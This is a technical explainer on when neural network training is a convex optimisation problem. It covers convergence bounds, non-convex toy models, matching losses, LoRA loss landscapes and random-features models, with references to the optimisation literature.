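# When training a neural network behaves like a convex problem: linear models, random features and the infinite-width limit

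## What is a convex training problem?

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, a long list of numbers, until its outputs on a set of examples are close to the right answers. This is a minimisation problem, in which a function gives the error at every setting of the parameters and the training algorithm searches for a setting where the error is low. The problem is convex when the function is shaped like a bowl or a trough, without separate valleys or passes between hills. On such a shape, an algorithm that moves downhill heads for the bottom, and there are good estimates of how long this takes.

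The error of an ordinary neural network is not convex, but the errors of some simpler models are. The errors of certain very wide networks are close enough to convex for mathematicians to prove that training succeeds. How much we can learn from such proofs depends on what exactly is convex, and in which variables.

### Models, losses and gradient descent

A model is a function $f(\theta; x)$ that turns an input $x$, such as an image coded as a list of numbers, into an output, where $\theta$ denotes all the parameters. A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, which are parameters, and then usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of a layer's output is a neuron, and the width $m$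 of a network is the number of neurons in a layer between the input and output.

A loss function $\ell$ puts a price on the gap between the model's output and the correct answer $y$. For numerical answers the standard choice is the squared loss, $\frac12(f-y)^2$. For yes-or-no questions, with the answers coded as $y = \pm 1$, it is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, which is close to zero when the output has the right sign and a large size. With $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the average training loss is

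$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(\theta; x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

As a function of $\theta$ this is the composed loss: a loss function applied to the output of a model.

Gradient descent starts from some $\theta_0$ and repeats the step $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$, where the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which $\mathcal{L}$ increases fastest and $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent replaces the full gradient with the gradient on one randomly chosen example or a small batch. This estimate is noisy but correct on average, and it can take much less computation than the full gradient, which uses all $n$ examples.

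A model is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than training constraints, so that many parameter settings usually fit the data exactly. A kernel is a function $K(x, x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are, as the inner product of their feature vectors. Generalisation is how well a trained model performs on data it was not trained on. Bach and Chizat (2022), in *Gradient descent on infinitely wide neural networks*, note that researchers often treat generalisation, a statistical question, separately from optimisation, the question of how to reach a low training loss. Convexity in the parameters directly affects only optimisation.

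### Convexity, strong convexity and smoothness

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. In symbols, for all parameter settings $\theta$ and $\phi$ and every $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathcal{L}\big(t\theta + (1-t)\phi\big) \le t\,\mathcal{L}(\theta) + (1-t)\,\mathcal{L}(\phi).$$

Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, describes a convex function as one that "always lies below its chords". To show that a function is not convex, it is therefore enough to find two points between which the function rises above the chord connecting them.

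A twice-differentiable function is convex exactly when its Hessian, the matrix of all its second derivatives, has no negative eigenvalue at any point. The eigenvalues are the function's curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, so a function that curves downward in even one direction at one point is not convex.

Strong convexity and smoothness bound a function's curvature. A function is $\mu$-strongly convex, for some $\mu > 0$, if subtracting $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ from it leaves a convex function. This means that every eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least $\mu$, so the function has no flat directions. A function is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, so no eigenvalue of its Hessian exceeds $\beta$ in absolute value.

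The least-squares loss is always convex but not always strongly convex. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, consider the loss $\frac12\|\Phi\theta - y\|^2$, where $\Phi$ is a fixed matrix with one row per example. Its Hessian is $\Phi^\top\Phi$ everywhere, which never has a negative eigenvalue, so the loss is convex for any data. It is strongly convex only if different $\theta$ always produce different predictions, which is impossible with more parameters than examples. An over-parameterised least-squares loss is therefore flat in some directions. Adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on large parameters, a standard practice, makes the loss curve upwards in those directions too, so the problem becomes strongly convex with $\mu$ at least $\lambda$.

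### What convexity guarantees

A differentiable convex function lies on or above each of its tangents: $\mathcal{L}(\phi) \ge \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)^\top(\phi - \theta)$ for all $\theta$ and $\phi$. If $\theta$ is a stationary point, meaning that the gradient there is zero, the second term vanishes and $\mathcal{L}(\phi) \ge \mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for every $\phi$. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum, so the gradient at a single point is enough to identify one. But a convex loss may have no stationary point. For example, if a linear model can separate its yes and no examples perfectly, the logistic loss keeps falling toward zero as the separating parameters grow, but never reaches it.

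If a minimiser $\theta^*$ exists, the standard theorems also bound how long training takes. Let $D$ be the distance from $\theta_0$ to $\theta^*$. A loss is $G$-Lipschitz if it changes by at most $G$ times the distance the parameters move. The bounds below follow from theorems that Garrigos and Gower prove.

| Convex loss | Method | Bound after $T$ steps | Steps for accuracy $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
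| $G$-Lipschitz on each example | Stochastic gradients, $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ | Expected excess loss at most $DG/\sqrt{T}$ | $D^2G^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| $\beta$-smooth | Gradient descent, $\eta = 1/\beta$ | Excess loss at most $\beta D^2/(2T)$ | $\beta D^2/(2\varepsilon)$ |
| $\beta$-smooth and $\mu$-strongly convex | Gradient descent, $\eta = 1/\beta$ | Squared distance to $\theta^*$ at most $(1-\mu/\beta)^T D^2$ | $(\beta/\mu)\log(D^2/\varepsilon)$ |

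The stochastic bound holds for the average of the parameter settings visited during training, even if the loss has kinks. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps at the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate, ten times as many at the $1/T$ rate, and a fixed number of extra steps, about $2.3\,\beta/\mu$, at the exponential rate. That fixed number can still be large. Bubeck remarks that in regularised logistic regression $\beta/\mu$ can be of the order of the number of training examples.

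The proof of the $1/T$ rate is short, and it shows where convexity does its work. Let $\delta_t$ be the excess loss at step $t$. Smoothness ensures that a step with $\eta = 1/\beta$ lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2/(2\beta)$, which would be useless if the gradient could be tiny far above the minimum. Convexity forbids that. By the tangent inequality, $\delta_t$ is at most the size of the gradient times the distance to $\theta^*$, and convexity with smoothness also keeps this distance from ever growing beyond $D$. The gradient is therefore at least $\delta_t/D$, and

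$$\delta_{t+1} \le \delta_t - \frac{\delta_t^2}{2\beta D^2}.$$

A quantity that loses a multiple of its own square at each step decays like $1/t$. Strong convexity gives a better lower bound, $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2 \ge 2\mu\delta_t$, under which $\delta_t$ shrinks by a constant factor at every step. (Some non-convex functions satisfy that inequality too, and it then goes by the name of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz, or PL, condition.)

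None of these bounds contains the number of parameters, which makes them attractive for models with billions of parameters, but $D$, $G$ and $\beta$ may grow with the size of the model. The bounds' assumptions cannot all hold at once. Garrigos and Gower prove that no function on the whole space is both strongly convex and Lipschitz, because the gradient of a strongly convex function must keep growing with distance from the minimum.

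For Lipschitz losses, Bubeck gives a lower bound that matches the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate: as long as $T$ is no larger than the number of parameters, no method that moves only along combinations of the gradients it has seen can beat that rate on every such function. For smooth losses the corresponding lower bound is $1/T^2$. Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent attains it, but plain gradient descent is only guaranteed $1/T$. That guarantee is a worst case over all problems with the same constants. *First-Order Algorithms Converge Faster than O(1/k) on Convex Problems* (2018) proves that gradient descent eventually beats $1/T$ on any fixed smooth convex function with a minimiser.

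Without convexity, or some substitute for it, the general theorems are much weaker. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type*, summarizes the usual result for smooth non-convex functions, which is that under suitable conditions stochastic gradient descent converges to a stationary point that is not a strict saddle. A saddle is a point that is a minimum along some directions and a maximum along others. The point reached may still be a poor local minimum. Bach and Chizat add that for general non-convex functions of a given regularity, quantitative guarantees of reaching the global minimum get exponentially worse as the dimension grows.

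### Convex in what?

"Convex" can describe a network in several largely unrelated senses. The squared and logistic losses are convex functions of the model's output $f$, whatever the model is. Training a huge neural network on them is therefore "convex" in this sense, but Bach and Chizat point out that the same loss is typically non-convex in the weights.

Other networks are convex in their inputs. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, designed an architecture whose output is a convex function of $x$ once the parameters are fixed. Every layer receives both the previous layer's result and the original input. The weights on the previous layer's result must be non-negative, the weights on the original input may have either sign, and the nonlinear function must be convex and non-decreasing, as the ReLU is. Convexity then carries from each layer to the next, because a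 sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is a convex non-decreasing function of a convex function. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) still uses essentially the same architecture. Convexity in the input helps after training, when one wants to find the input that minimises the output, such as the action with the lowest predicted cost. Training such a network remains a non-convex problem, as Amos and colleagues note in a footnote.

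Gradient descent updates the parameters $\theta$, so the guarantees of the previous section apply to training only if $\mathcal{L}$ is convex in $\theta$. From here on, a convex training problem is one that meets this condition.

### The smallest failure

A two-layer network with one weight per layer, $a$ and then $b$, and no nonlinear function computes $f(a, b; x) = abx$. If it is trained with the squared loss on a single example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, the loss as a function of the weights is $\frac12(ab-1)^2$. The model is linear in its input and the squared loss is quadratic in the model's output, so each is convex in that variable.

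In the parameters it is not. The loss is 0 at $(1,1)$ and 0 again at $(-1,-1)$, but at their midpoint, the origin, it is $\frac12$. The chord lies at height zero and the graph rises above it. The Hessian gives the same verdict:

$$\nabla^2\mathcal{L} = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab-1 \\ 2ab-1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{which at the origin is } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

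with eigenvalues $1$ and $-1$. The loss curves upwards along the line $a = -b$ and downwards along $a = b$. The gradient at the origin is zero, so here is a stationary point that is not a minimum. Gradient descent started exactly there never moves, and if it starts on the line $a = -b$ with small steps it slides into the origin and stops.

A random starting point misses that line with probability one, so this matters little. In *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima*, Ginsburg (2020) studies the same loss without the factor ½. Its minimisers form the hyperbola $ab = 1$, and every other stationary point is a saddle, a result Ginsburg credits to Baldi and Hornik. Training this model nearly always works if the steps are small enough, even though theorems about convex functions don't apply to it.

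There is also a second failure, because no fixed step size is small enough everywhere. At a minimiser the Hessian has eigenvalues $0$ and $a^2 + b^2$. The second is 2 at $(1,1)$ but grows without limit further out along the hyperbola, so no single $\beta$ works for the whole plane. Ginsburg shows that for any fixed step size there are points close to the hyperbola from which a step of gradient descent increases the loss.

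The loss is not convex near its minimisers either. The determinant of the Hessian is $(1-ab)(3ab-1)$, which is negative whenever $ab > 1$, so every neighbourhood of every minimiser contains points where the loss curves downward in some direction. This negative curvature is mild close to the minimisers. At $a = b = \sqrt{1.1}$ the eigenvalues are $2.3$ and $-0.1$, and the negative one tends to zero as the point approaches the hyperbola $ab = 1$. The loss also remains non-convex if the weights are restricted to positive values, as input-convex networks do in their later layers. It is zero at $(2, \frac12)$ and $(\frac12, 2)$ but about $0.16$ halfway between them.

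The non-convexity arises because the set of perfect solutions is curved. The minimisers of a convex function always form a convex set, because the function cannot rise above its minimum on the line segment between two of them. Wojtowytsch applies this to over-parameterised models in general. If a model with $p$ parameters and $k$ outputs is sufficiently smooth in its parameters, can fit any labels on $n$ examples, and has $p > nk$, then for almost every choice of labels the solutions with zero loss form a surface of dimension $p - nk$. In the toy problem this dimension is $2 - 1 = 1$, so the surface is a curve. Such a surface is convex only if it is completely flat, and there is no reason to expect that when the model is nonlinear in its parameters. Wojtowytsch concludes that the losses of deep networks are typically non-convex even close to their minimisers. If the toy model is instead the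 sum $a + b$, which is affine in the parameters (a fixed term plus a weighted sum of them), the solutions form the straight line $a + b = 1$. The Hessian then has eigenvalues 0 and 2 everywhere, so the loss is convex.

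## Which models keep a convex loss convex in the parameters?

The sum $a+b$ gave a convex loss and the product $ab$ did not. If a model's output is affine in its parameters, as $a+b$ is, every convex loss on that output is also convex in the parameters. Only affine models have this property for every convex loss, although some others have it for particular losses.

### The composition rule and its converse

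An output that is affine in the parameters has the form

$$f(\theta; x) = b(x) + \Phi(x)^\top\theta,$$

where the features $\Phi(x)$ are numbers computed from the input and $b(x)$ is a fixed offset. Both may be as nonlinear in $x$ as one likes, but neither may depend on $\theta$. The output at a mixture of two parameter settings is then the same mixture of their outputs. Leaving out $x$ and $y$, a convex loss therefore satisfies

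$$\ell\big(f(t\theta + (1-t)\phi)\big) = \ell\big(t f(\theta) + (1-t) f(\phi)\big) \le t\,\ell(f(\theta)) + (1-t)\,\ell(f(\phi)),$$

which is the definition of convexity in $\theta$. Averaging over the training examples preserves this, because a sum of convex functions is convex. The argument also covers models with several outputs, such as one score for each class.

For the converse, suppose a model $f$ keeps every convex loss convex in $\theta$. The losses $\ell(z) = z$ and $\ell(z) = -z$ are both convex, and composing them with the model gives $f$ and $-f$. Both must therefore be convex in $\theta$, which makes $f$ both convex and concave. The graph of $f$ then coincides with the chord between any two parameter settings, so $f$ is affine in $\theta$.

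The loss $-z$ has no minimum, so nobody uses it for training, but the squared loss leads to the same conclusion if the targets can be any real number. Up to a constant, $\frac12(f-y)^2$ equals $\frac12 f^2 - yf$. Dividing by $|y|$ preserves convexity, and the result tends to $f$ as $y \to -\infty$ and to $-f$ as $y \to +\infty$. Limits of convex functions are convex, so $f$ is again both convex and concave.

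### The exception for increasing losses

With one fixed loss, an affine output is sufficient but not necessary. If $f$ is twice differentiable, the Hessian of the composed loss on one example is

$$\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell(f) = \ell''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + \ell'(f)\,\nabla^2 f.$$

For a convex loss, the first term never has a negative eigenvalue. The second is zero if $f$ is affine in $\theta$, and it has no negative eigenvalues if $\ell$ is increasing and $f$ is convex in $\theta$. In both cases, the loss is convex in $\theta$.

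This usually fails for classification data, because they contain both labels. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{f})$ for the label $-1$, which increases with the output, and $\log(1+e^{-f})$ for the label $+1$, which decreases. If $f = \theta^2$, the loss for the label $-1$ is convex in $\theta$, but the loss for the label $+1$ is $\log(1+e^{-\theta^2})$, which has its maximum at $\theta = 0$ and so is not convex. For a general model, the Hessian of the loss for the label $+1$ is $(1-\sigma)(\sigma\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top - \nabla^2 f)$, where $\sigma = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. The loss therefore curves downwards in any direction in which $f$ has zero slope but curves upwards. A model that is convex but not affine keeps both losses convex only if $\nabla^2 f \preceq \sigma\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ everywhere, which means it can curve only along its gradient, and only slightly. The total loss can still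 be convex if the examples with the label $-1$ add enough upward curvature, but this is not guaranteed. The squared loss has the same problem, since it decreases below the target and increases above it.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2022) ran into this limit in *Parameter Convex Neural Networks*. They applied the composition idea from the input-convex networks of Amos and colleagues to the weights instead of the inputs. They replaced every weight $w$ with an exponential such as $e^w$. Multiplying two weights then adds their exponents, and $e^{v+w}$ is convex in $(v,w)$, unlike $vw$. If the inputs are positive and the nonlinear function meets some conditions, the output of a two-layer network is convex in all its weights. The softplus function $\log(1+e^z)$, a smooth version of the ReLU, meets these conditions. Deeper networks needed a stricter condition, and they found no practical function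 that satisfies it. They also wrote that they had "no idea" how to make the classification loss convex. All their experiments were on classification, where their proof covers the network's outputs but not its training loss.

### The curvature of a model that is linear in its parameters

For an affine model, the Hessian of the average loss over $n$ examples is

$$\nabla^2\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell''_i\,\Phi(x_i)\Phi(x_i)^\top = \frac{1}{n}\,\Phi^\top D\,\Phi.$$

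Here $\Phi$ is the matrix with one row of features per example, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the curvature $\ell''_i$ of the loss at each prediction. The curvature of the average loss along a direction $v$ is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell''_i\,(\Phi(x_i)^\top v)^2$. Each term is the curvature of the loss at one prediction times the squared rate at which that prediction changes along $v$. Neither factor can be negative.

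Since $\Phi$ has only $n$ rows, the Hessian has rank at most $n$. If the model has $p > n$ parameters, there are at least $p-n$ linearly independent directions $v$ with $\Phi v = 0$. For example, a model with 10,000 parameters and 1,000 training examples has at least 9,000 such directions. Moving the parameters any distance along one of them changes no prediction on the training data, so the loss stays constant. Predictions on new inputs generally do change, so the training loss alone doesn't determine them. Gradient descent never moves the parameters in these directions, because each gradient is a combination of the training examples' feature vectors. The trained model's predictions on new inputs therefore generally depend on its initial parameters.

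A ridge penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. This makes the loss strongly convex, as it did for least squares earlier, so the loss has exactly one minimiser. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) includes a proof of this for linear classifiers with any number of classes.

The penalty also affects the speed of training. If no feature vector is longer than $R$ and $\ell''$ is at most 1, as it is for the squared and logistic losses, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most $R^2 + \lambda$. The ratio $\beta/\mu$, which sets the number of steps, is then at most $1 + R^2/\lambda$. Bach and Chizat give the following estimates, up to constants. Gradient descent needs about $(R^2/\lambda)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, and each step uses all $n$ examples. Stochastic gradient descent needs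 about $R^2/(\lambda\varepsilon)$ steps, but each uses a single example. Variance-reduced methods, which correct the noise in stochastic gradients, process about $(n + R^2/\lambda)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ examples in total. With a million examples, $R = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, they process about a thousand times fewer examples than gradient descent.

### Several classes

A classifier with $K$ classes produces a vector $z$ of $K$ scores, often called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Its Hessian with respect to the scores is $\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. For any direction $v$, let $\bar v = \sum_j p_j v_j$ be the average of its entries, weighted by the probabilities. The curvature along $v$ is then

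$$v^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)v = \sum_k p_k\,(v_k - \bar v)^2,$$

which is the variance of a random variable that takes the value $v_k$ with probability $p_k$. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in the scores.

The cross-entropy loss is not strictly convex in the scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss is flat along the all-ones vector. *On Dissipativity of Cross-Entropy Loss in Training ResNets* (2024) proves that the curvature is positive in every direction orthogonal to that vector. This curvature has no positive lower bound over all scores, but *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) shows that it is at least $e^{-2B}/K$ for $K$ classes if all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. For ten classes and $B = 5$, the bound is about 0.000005.

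The loss of a linear softmax classifier is convex in its weights but has flat directions even with plenty of data, because adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally. Each example contributes a matrix of rank $K-1$ to the Hessian, whose rank is therefore at most $n(K-1)$. *GPU Accelerated Sub-Sampled Newton's Method* (2018) removes this redundancy in the weights by fixing one class as a reference, after which the loss is strictly convex if the columns of the data matrix are linearly independent.

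### Where the squashing function goes

For two classes, the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is usually used to convert a score, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. If the sigmoid counts as part of the model, the output is no longer affine in the parameters, and whether the loss is still convex depends on the loss function applied to the probability.

Suppose the correct answer is 1 and the loss is the squared error on the probability, $\frac12(\sigma(z)-1)^2$. Its derivative in the score is $-\sigma(1-\sigma)^2$, and its curvature is

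$$-\sigma(1-\sigma)^2(1-3\sigma).$$

The squared error $\frac12(1-\sigma(z))^2$ has negative curvature in the score $z$ whenever $\sigma < \frac13$, that is, for scores below $-\ln 2 \approx -0.69$. The logistic loss $-\log\sigma(z)$ has derivative $-(1-\sigma)$ and curvature $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is always positive. At a score of $-5$, the model gives the correct answer a probability below 1%. The derivative there is about $-0.007$ for the squared error and $-0.993$ for the logistic loss, so training on the squared error barely corrects a model that is confidently wrong.

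The logistic loss works because its logarithm is matched to the sigmoid. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, describe how to find such a loss for any increasing, differentiable output function $h$. The matching loss is

$$\ell_h(z, y) = \int_{h^{-1}(y)}^{z} \big(h(s) - y\big)\,ds.$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to the score $z$ is the prediction error, $h(z) - y$, and its curvature is $h'(z)$, which is never negative. It is the squared loss when $h$ is the identity and the logistic loss when $h$ is the sigmoid. In *Selective Matching Losses*, Shamir and Warmuth (2025) design new losses in the same way. They choose an $h$ that is steep, which makes the loss more curved, where accurate scores matter most, for instance among the highest-ranked items in a recommendation system.

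Matching is sufficient for convexity but not necessary. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, found the exact condition. They start from a proper loss, which is a loss on predicted probabilities whose expected value is lowest when the prediction is the true probability. Any smooth loss of this kind has a weight function $w(x)$, which is positive if the true probability is the only minimiser. It describes how heavily the loss penalises errors near each probability $x$. For the squared loss $w(x) = 1$, and for the log loss $w(x) = 1/(x(1-x))$. A link function $\psi$ converts probabilities into scores; for the sigmoid it is $\psi(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$. The loss is convex in the score for both labels if and only if, for all $x$ between 0 and 1,

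$$-\frac1x \;\le\; \frac{d}{dx}\log\frac{w(x)}{\psi'(x)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-x}.$$

For the log loss with the sigmoid, $w = \psi'$, so the middle expression is zero and the condition always holds. For the squared loss with the sigmoid, the middle expression is $(1-2x)/(x(1-x))$. The right-hand inequality then fails for $x < \frac13$, which is the $-\ln 2$ threshold again, and the left-hand inequality, which applies to the other label, fails for $x > \frac23$. A later paper, *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses* (2012), extended the theory to more than two classes and showed how to make any proper loss convex by choosing a suitable link.

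Convexity has drawbacks, however. The 2009 paper proves that, with a link that covers the whole real line, no convex loss of this type can come arbitrarily close to counting mistakes. It also proves that every convex proper loss is sensitive to mislabelled examples. Some popular losses are not convex even in the scores. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (2022) proves only local convexity for the focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that puts less weight on examples the model already gets right.

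### How bad a single neuron can be

Auer and colleagues also showed that a mismatched loss can create many local minima. They considered one neuron with $d$ weights and output $h(w^\top x)$, and any loss that is continuous and bounded as a function of the score, such as squared error on a sigmoid. For any $n$ and $d$, they constructed $n$ training examples for which the training loss has at least $\lfloor n/d\rfloor^d$ separate local minima, which is ten billion for 100 examples and 10 weights.

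The construction starts with a single weight. Each example contributes a curve with a dip, which flattens out far from the dip because the loss is bounded. Scaling up an example's input moves its dip closer to zero, so the dips of several examples can be placed side by side, each on the flat part of the other curves. Adding the curves preserves all the dips, so $n$ examples produce $n$ local minima. For $d$ weights, each example has only one nonzero input, and the examples are divided equally among the weights. The total loss is then a sum of $d$ functions, each depending on a different weight, and every combination of their minima is a local minimum. Ten examples with two weights give $5^2 = 25$ local minima.

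This is a worst case, and the 1996 paper left open whether natural data behave this way. In its construction, no setting of the weights fits every example. The paper also proved that if a perfect fit exists and $h$ is monotone, the loss never decreases along a straight line away from that fit, so there cannot be separate valleys.

Gradient descent can fail to train a single ReLU neuron even when the neuron can fit its data perfectly. Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, found that this happens for some bounded input distributions. One way it can get stuck is if the initial score is negative on every input, because the ReLU then outputs zero everywhere and the gradient is zero. *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (2023) avoids the non-convexity by replacing the squared loss on a neuron with a convex surrogate.

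### Sorting real models

Classifying a model requires knowing which parameters training changes and whether the scores are affine in them. The table assumes a loss that is convex in the scores, such as the squared loss or cross-entropy.

| Model | What training changes | Composed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, logistic and softmax regression | Weights on the inputs | Convex |
| Kernel machine | One coefficient per training example | Convex |
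| Random-features model | Output weights on frozen random features | Convex |
| Linear probe, last-layer retraining | Output weights on a trained network's frozen features | Convex |
| Linearised network | All parameters, in a first-order approximation | Convex |
| Matrix factorisation, deep linear network | Two or more matrices that multiply each other | Not convex, except in trivial cases |
| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | Two factors of an update to a weight matrix | Not convex, except in trivial cases |
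| Ordinary neural network | All weights | Not convex, except in trivial cases |

A kernel machine predicts $\sum_j \alpha_j K(x_j, x)$, a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. It can be very nonlinear in $x$, but it is linear in the coefficients $\alpha_j$. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations to find out what information they contain. Its loss is convex, so when a probe fails to find a pattern, a bad local minimum is not the cause.

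Retraining only the last layer is convex for the same reason, and with the squared loss and a ridge penalty it has a closed-form solution. In *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization*, Galashov, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) use this to recompute the best last layer throughout training, while gradient steps adjust the rest of the network. But they proved that, unless all the targets are zero, the loss with the best last layer substituted in is non-convex even as a function of the features, and has stationary points that are not global minima. For example, setting all the features to zero gives a stationary point, because the best last layer under a ridge penalty is then also zero and small changes to the features have no first-order effect on the loss.

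A symmetry argument applies to models that multiply trained matrices. Matrix factorisation approximates a table of numbers by a product $UV^\top$. The pairs $(U,V)$ and $(-U,-V)$ give the same product and so the same loss, and their midpoint is $(0,0)$. A convex loss would be no higher at $(0,0)$ than at any $(U,V)$, so the loss can be convex only if the zero matrix is already the best approximation. The same argument applies to a deep linear network, which multiplies several weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Flipping the signs of two of the matrices leaves the output unchanged, and at the midpoint both matrices are zero, so the output is zero.

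Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer of an ordinary network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output. Averaging the parameters over all possible orders makes the neurons in that layer identical, so the layer can do no more than a single neuron could. If the loss were convex, the averaged network's loss would be no higher than the original's. The loss can therefore be convex only if a network with one neuron per hidden layer can reach as low a loss as any wider one.

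LoRA is the most widely used of these non-convex models. It fine-tunes a large model by freezing a weight matrix $W_0$ and learning an update $UV^\top$ of low rank $r$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $r = 16$, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. By the sign-flip argument, the loss in $(U,V)$ is convex only if no update of this form improves on the original model. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, point out that the non-convexity has two sources, the product $UV^\top$ and the network itself. Linearising the network removes only the second, so a convex problem also requires holding $U$ or $V$ fixed.

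LoRA training is non-convex, but it need not get stuck. Kim and colleagues assume that some low-rank update minimises the full fine-tuning loss plus a suitable penalty, and that near this update the curvature along low-rank directions lies between $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta$. If $\beta < 2\alpha$, every local minimum in that region is global. Otherwise bad local minima may exist, but they have the full rank $r$ and lie far from the good solution.

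Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, extended the guarantee to larger ratios $\beta/\alpha$ for cross-entropy loss and a single adapted matrix. With $\delta = (\beta-\alpha)/(\beta+\alpha)$, and $r_\star$ for the rank of the best update, there are no bad local minima if

$$\frac{r}{r_\star} > \left(\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^2.$$

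At $\delta = \frac13$, where $\beta = 2\alpha$, any rank above $r_\star$ is enough. At $\delta = \frac12$ the adapter needs more than four times the rank of the best update, and at $\delta = 0.8$ more than 64 times. Both theorems require $\alpha > 0$, an assumption about the network and the data that the choice of loss cannot guarantee.

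## What does convexity give a random-features model?

A random-features model is a two-layer neural network in which training changes only the output weights. The inner weights keep their random starting values, so the output is affine in the trained parameters, and every convex loss is also convex in those parameters. The guarantees for gradient descent therefore apply in full. Convexity also gives exact formulas for the test error, the average error on new data, which show that it can be very high even when training has found a global minimum.

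### Drawing, freezing and fitting

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced the model in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel machines. To build one, draw $m$ weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_m$ at random, without looking at the data. Freeze them, and turn every input $x$ into $m$ features $\sigma(w_j^\top x)$, where $\sigma$ now stands for any fixed nonlinear function, such as the ReLU. Then fit the output weights $\theta$ in

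$$f(\theta; x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m \theta_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x)$$

by minimising a convex loss, usually with a ridge penalty. With the squared loss, the fit only requires solving $m$ linear equations in $m$ unknowns.

### How many features match a kernel?

The model's kernel is the inner product of the feature vectors of two inputs,

$$K_m(x, x') = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \sigma(w_j^\top x)\,\sigma(w_j^\top x').$$

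This is an average of $m$ independent random terms, so as $m$ grows it approaches its expected value, a fixed kernel $K(x,x')$.

Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, illustrate this with the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/(2s^2)}$. Draw each $w_j$ from a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/s^2$ in every coordinate, draw a phase $b_j$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, and use the feature $\sqrt2\cos(w_j^\top x + b_j)$. The product of this feature at two inputs is

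$$2\cos(w^\top x + b)\cos(w^\top x' + b) = \cos\big(w^\top(x-x')\big) + \cos\big(w^\top(x+x') + 2b\big).$$

The second term averages to zero over $b$, and the first averages to exactly the Gaussian kernel over $w$. The variance of the product is at most 1, so the typical error of $K_m$ is at most $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.01 with 10,000 features.

This is accurate enough if the resulting predictions are about as good as the kernel machine's. Kernel ridge regression, which is a kernel machine with the squared loss and a ridge penalty, stores an $n \times n$ matrix and takes about $n^3$ operations. Random features need an $n \times m$ matrix and about $nm^2$ operations, which saves a lot only if $m$ is much smaller than $n$. For any Lipschitz loss, Rahimi and Recht's bound limits the excess test error to the order of $1/\sqrt n + 1/\sqrt m$, so matching a kernel machine's $1/\sqrt n$ seemed to require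 about as many features as examples, which would not save much.

For the squared loss, Rudi and Rosasco proved that on the order of $\sqrt n\log n$ random features are enough for an excess error of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is the same rate as exact kernel ridge regression and the best possible in the worst case. They assume that the targets and features are bounded and that the kernel's function space contains a best predictor, and they set $\lambda = 1/\sqrt n$. With a million examples and a constant factor of 1, this means about 14,000 features, and the feature matrix takes about 70 times less memory than the kernel matrix.

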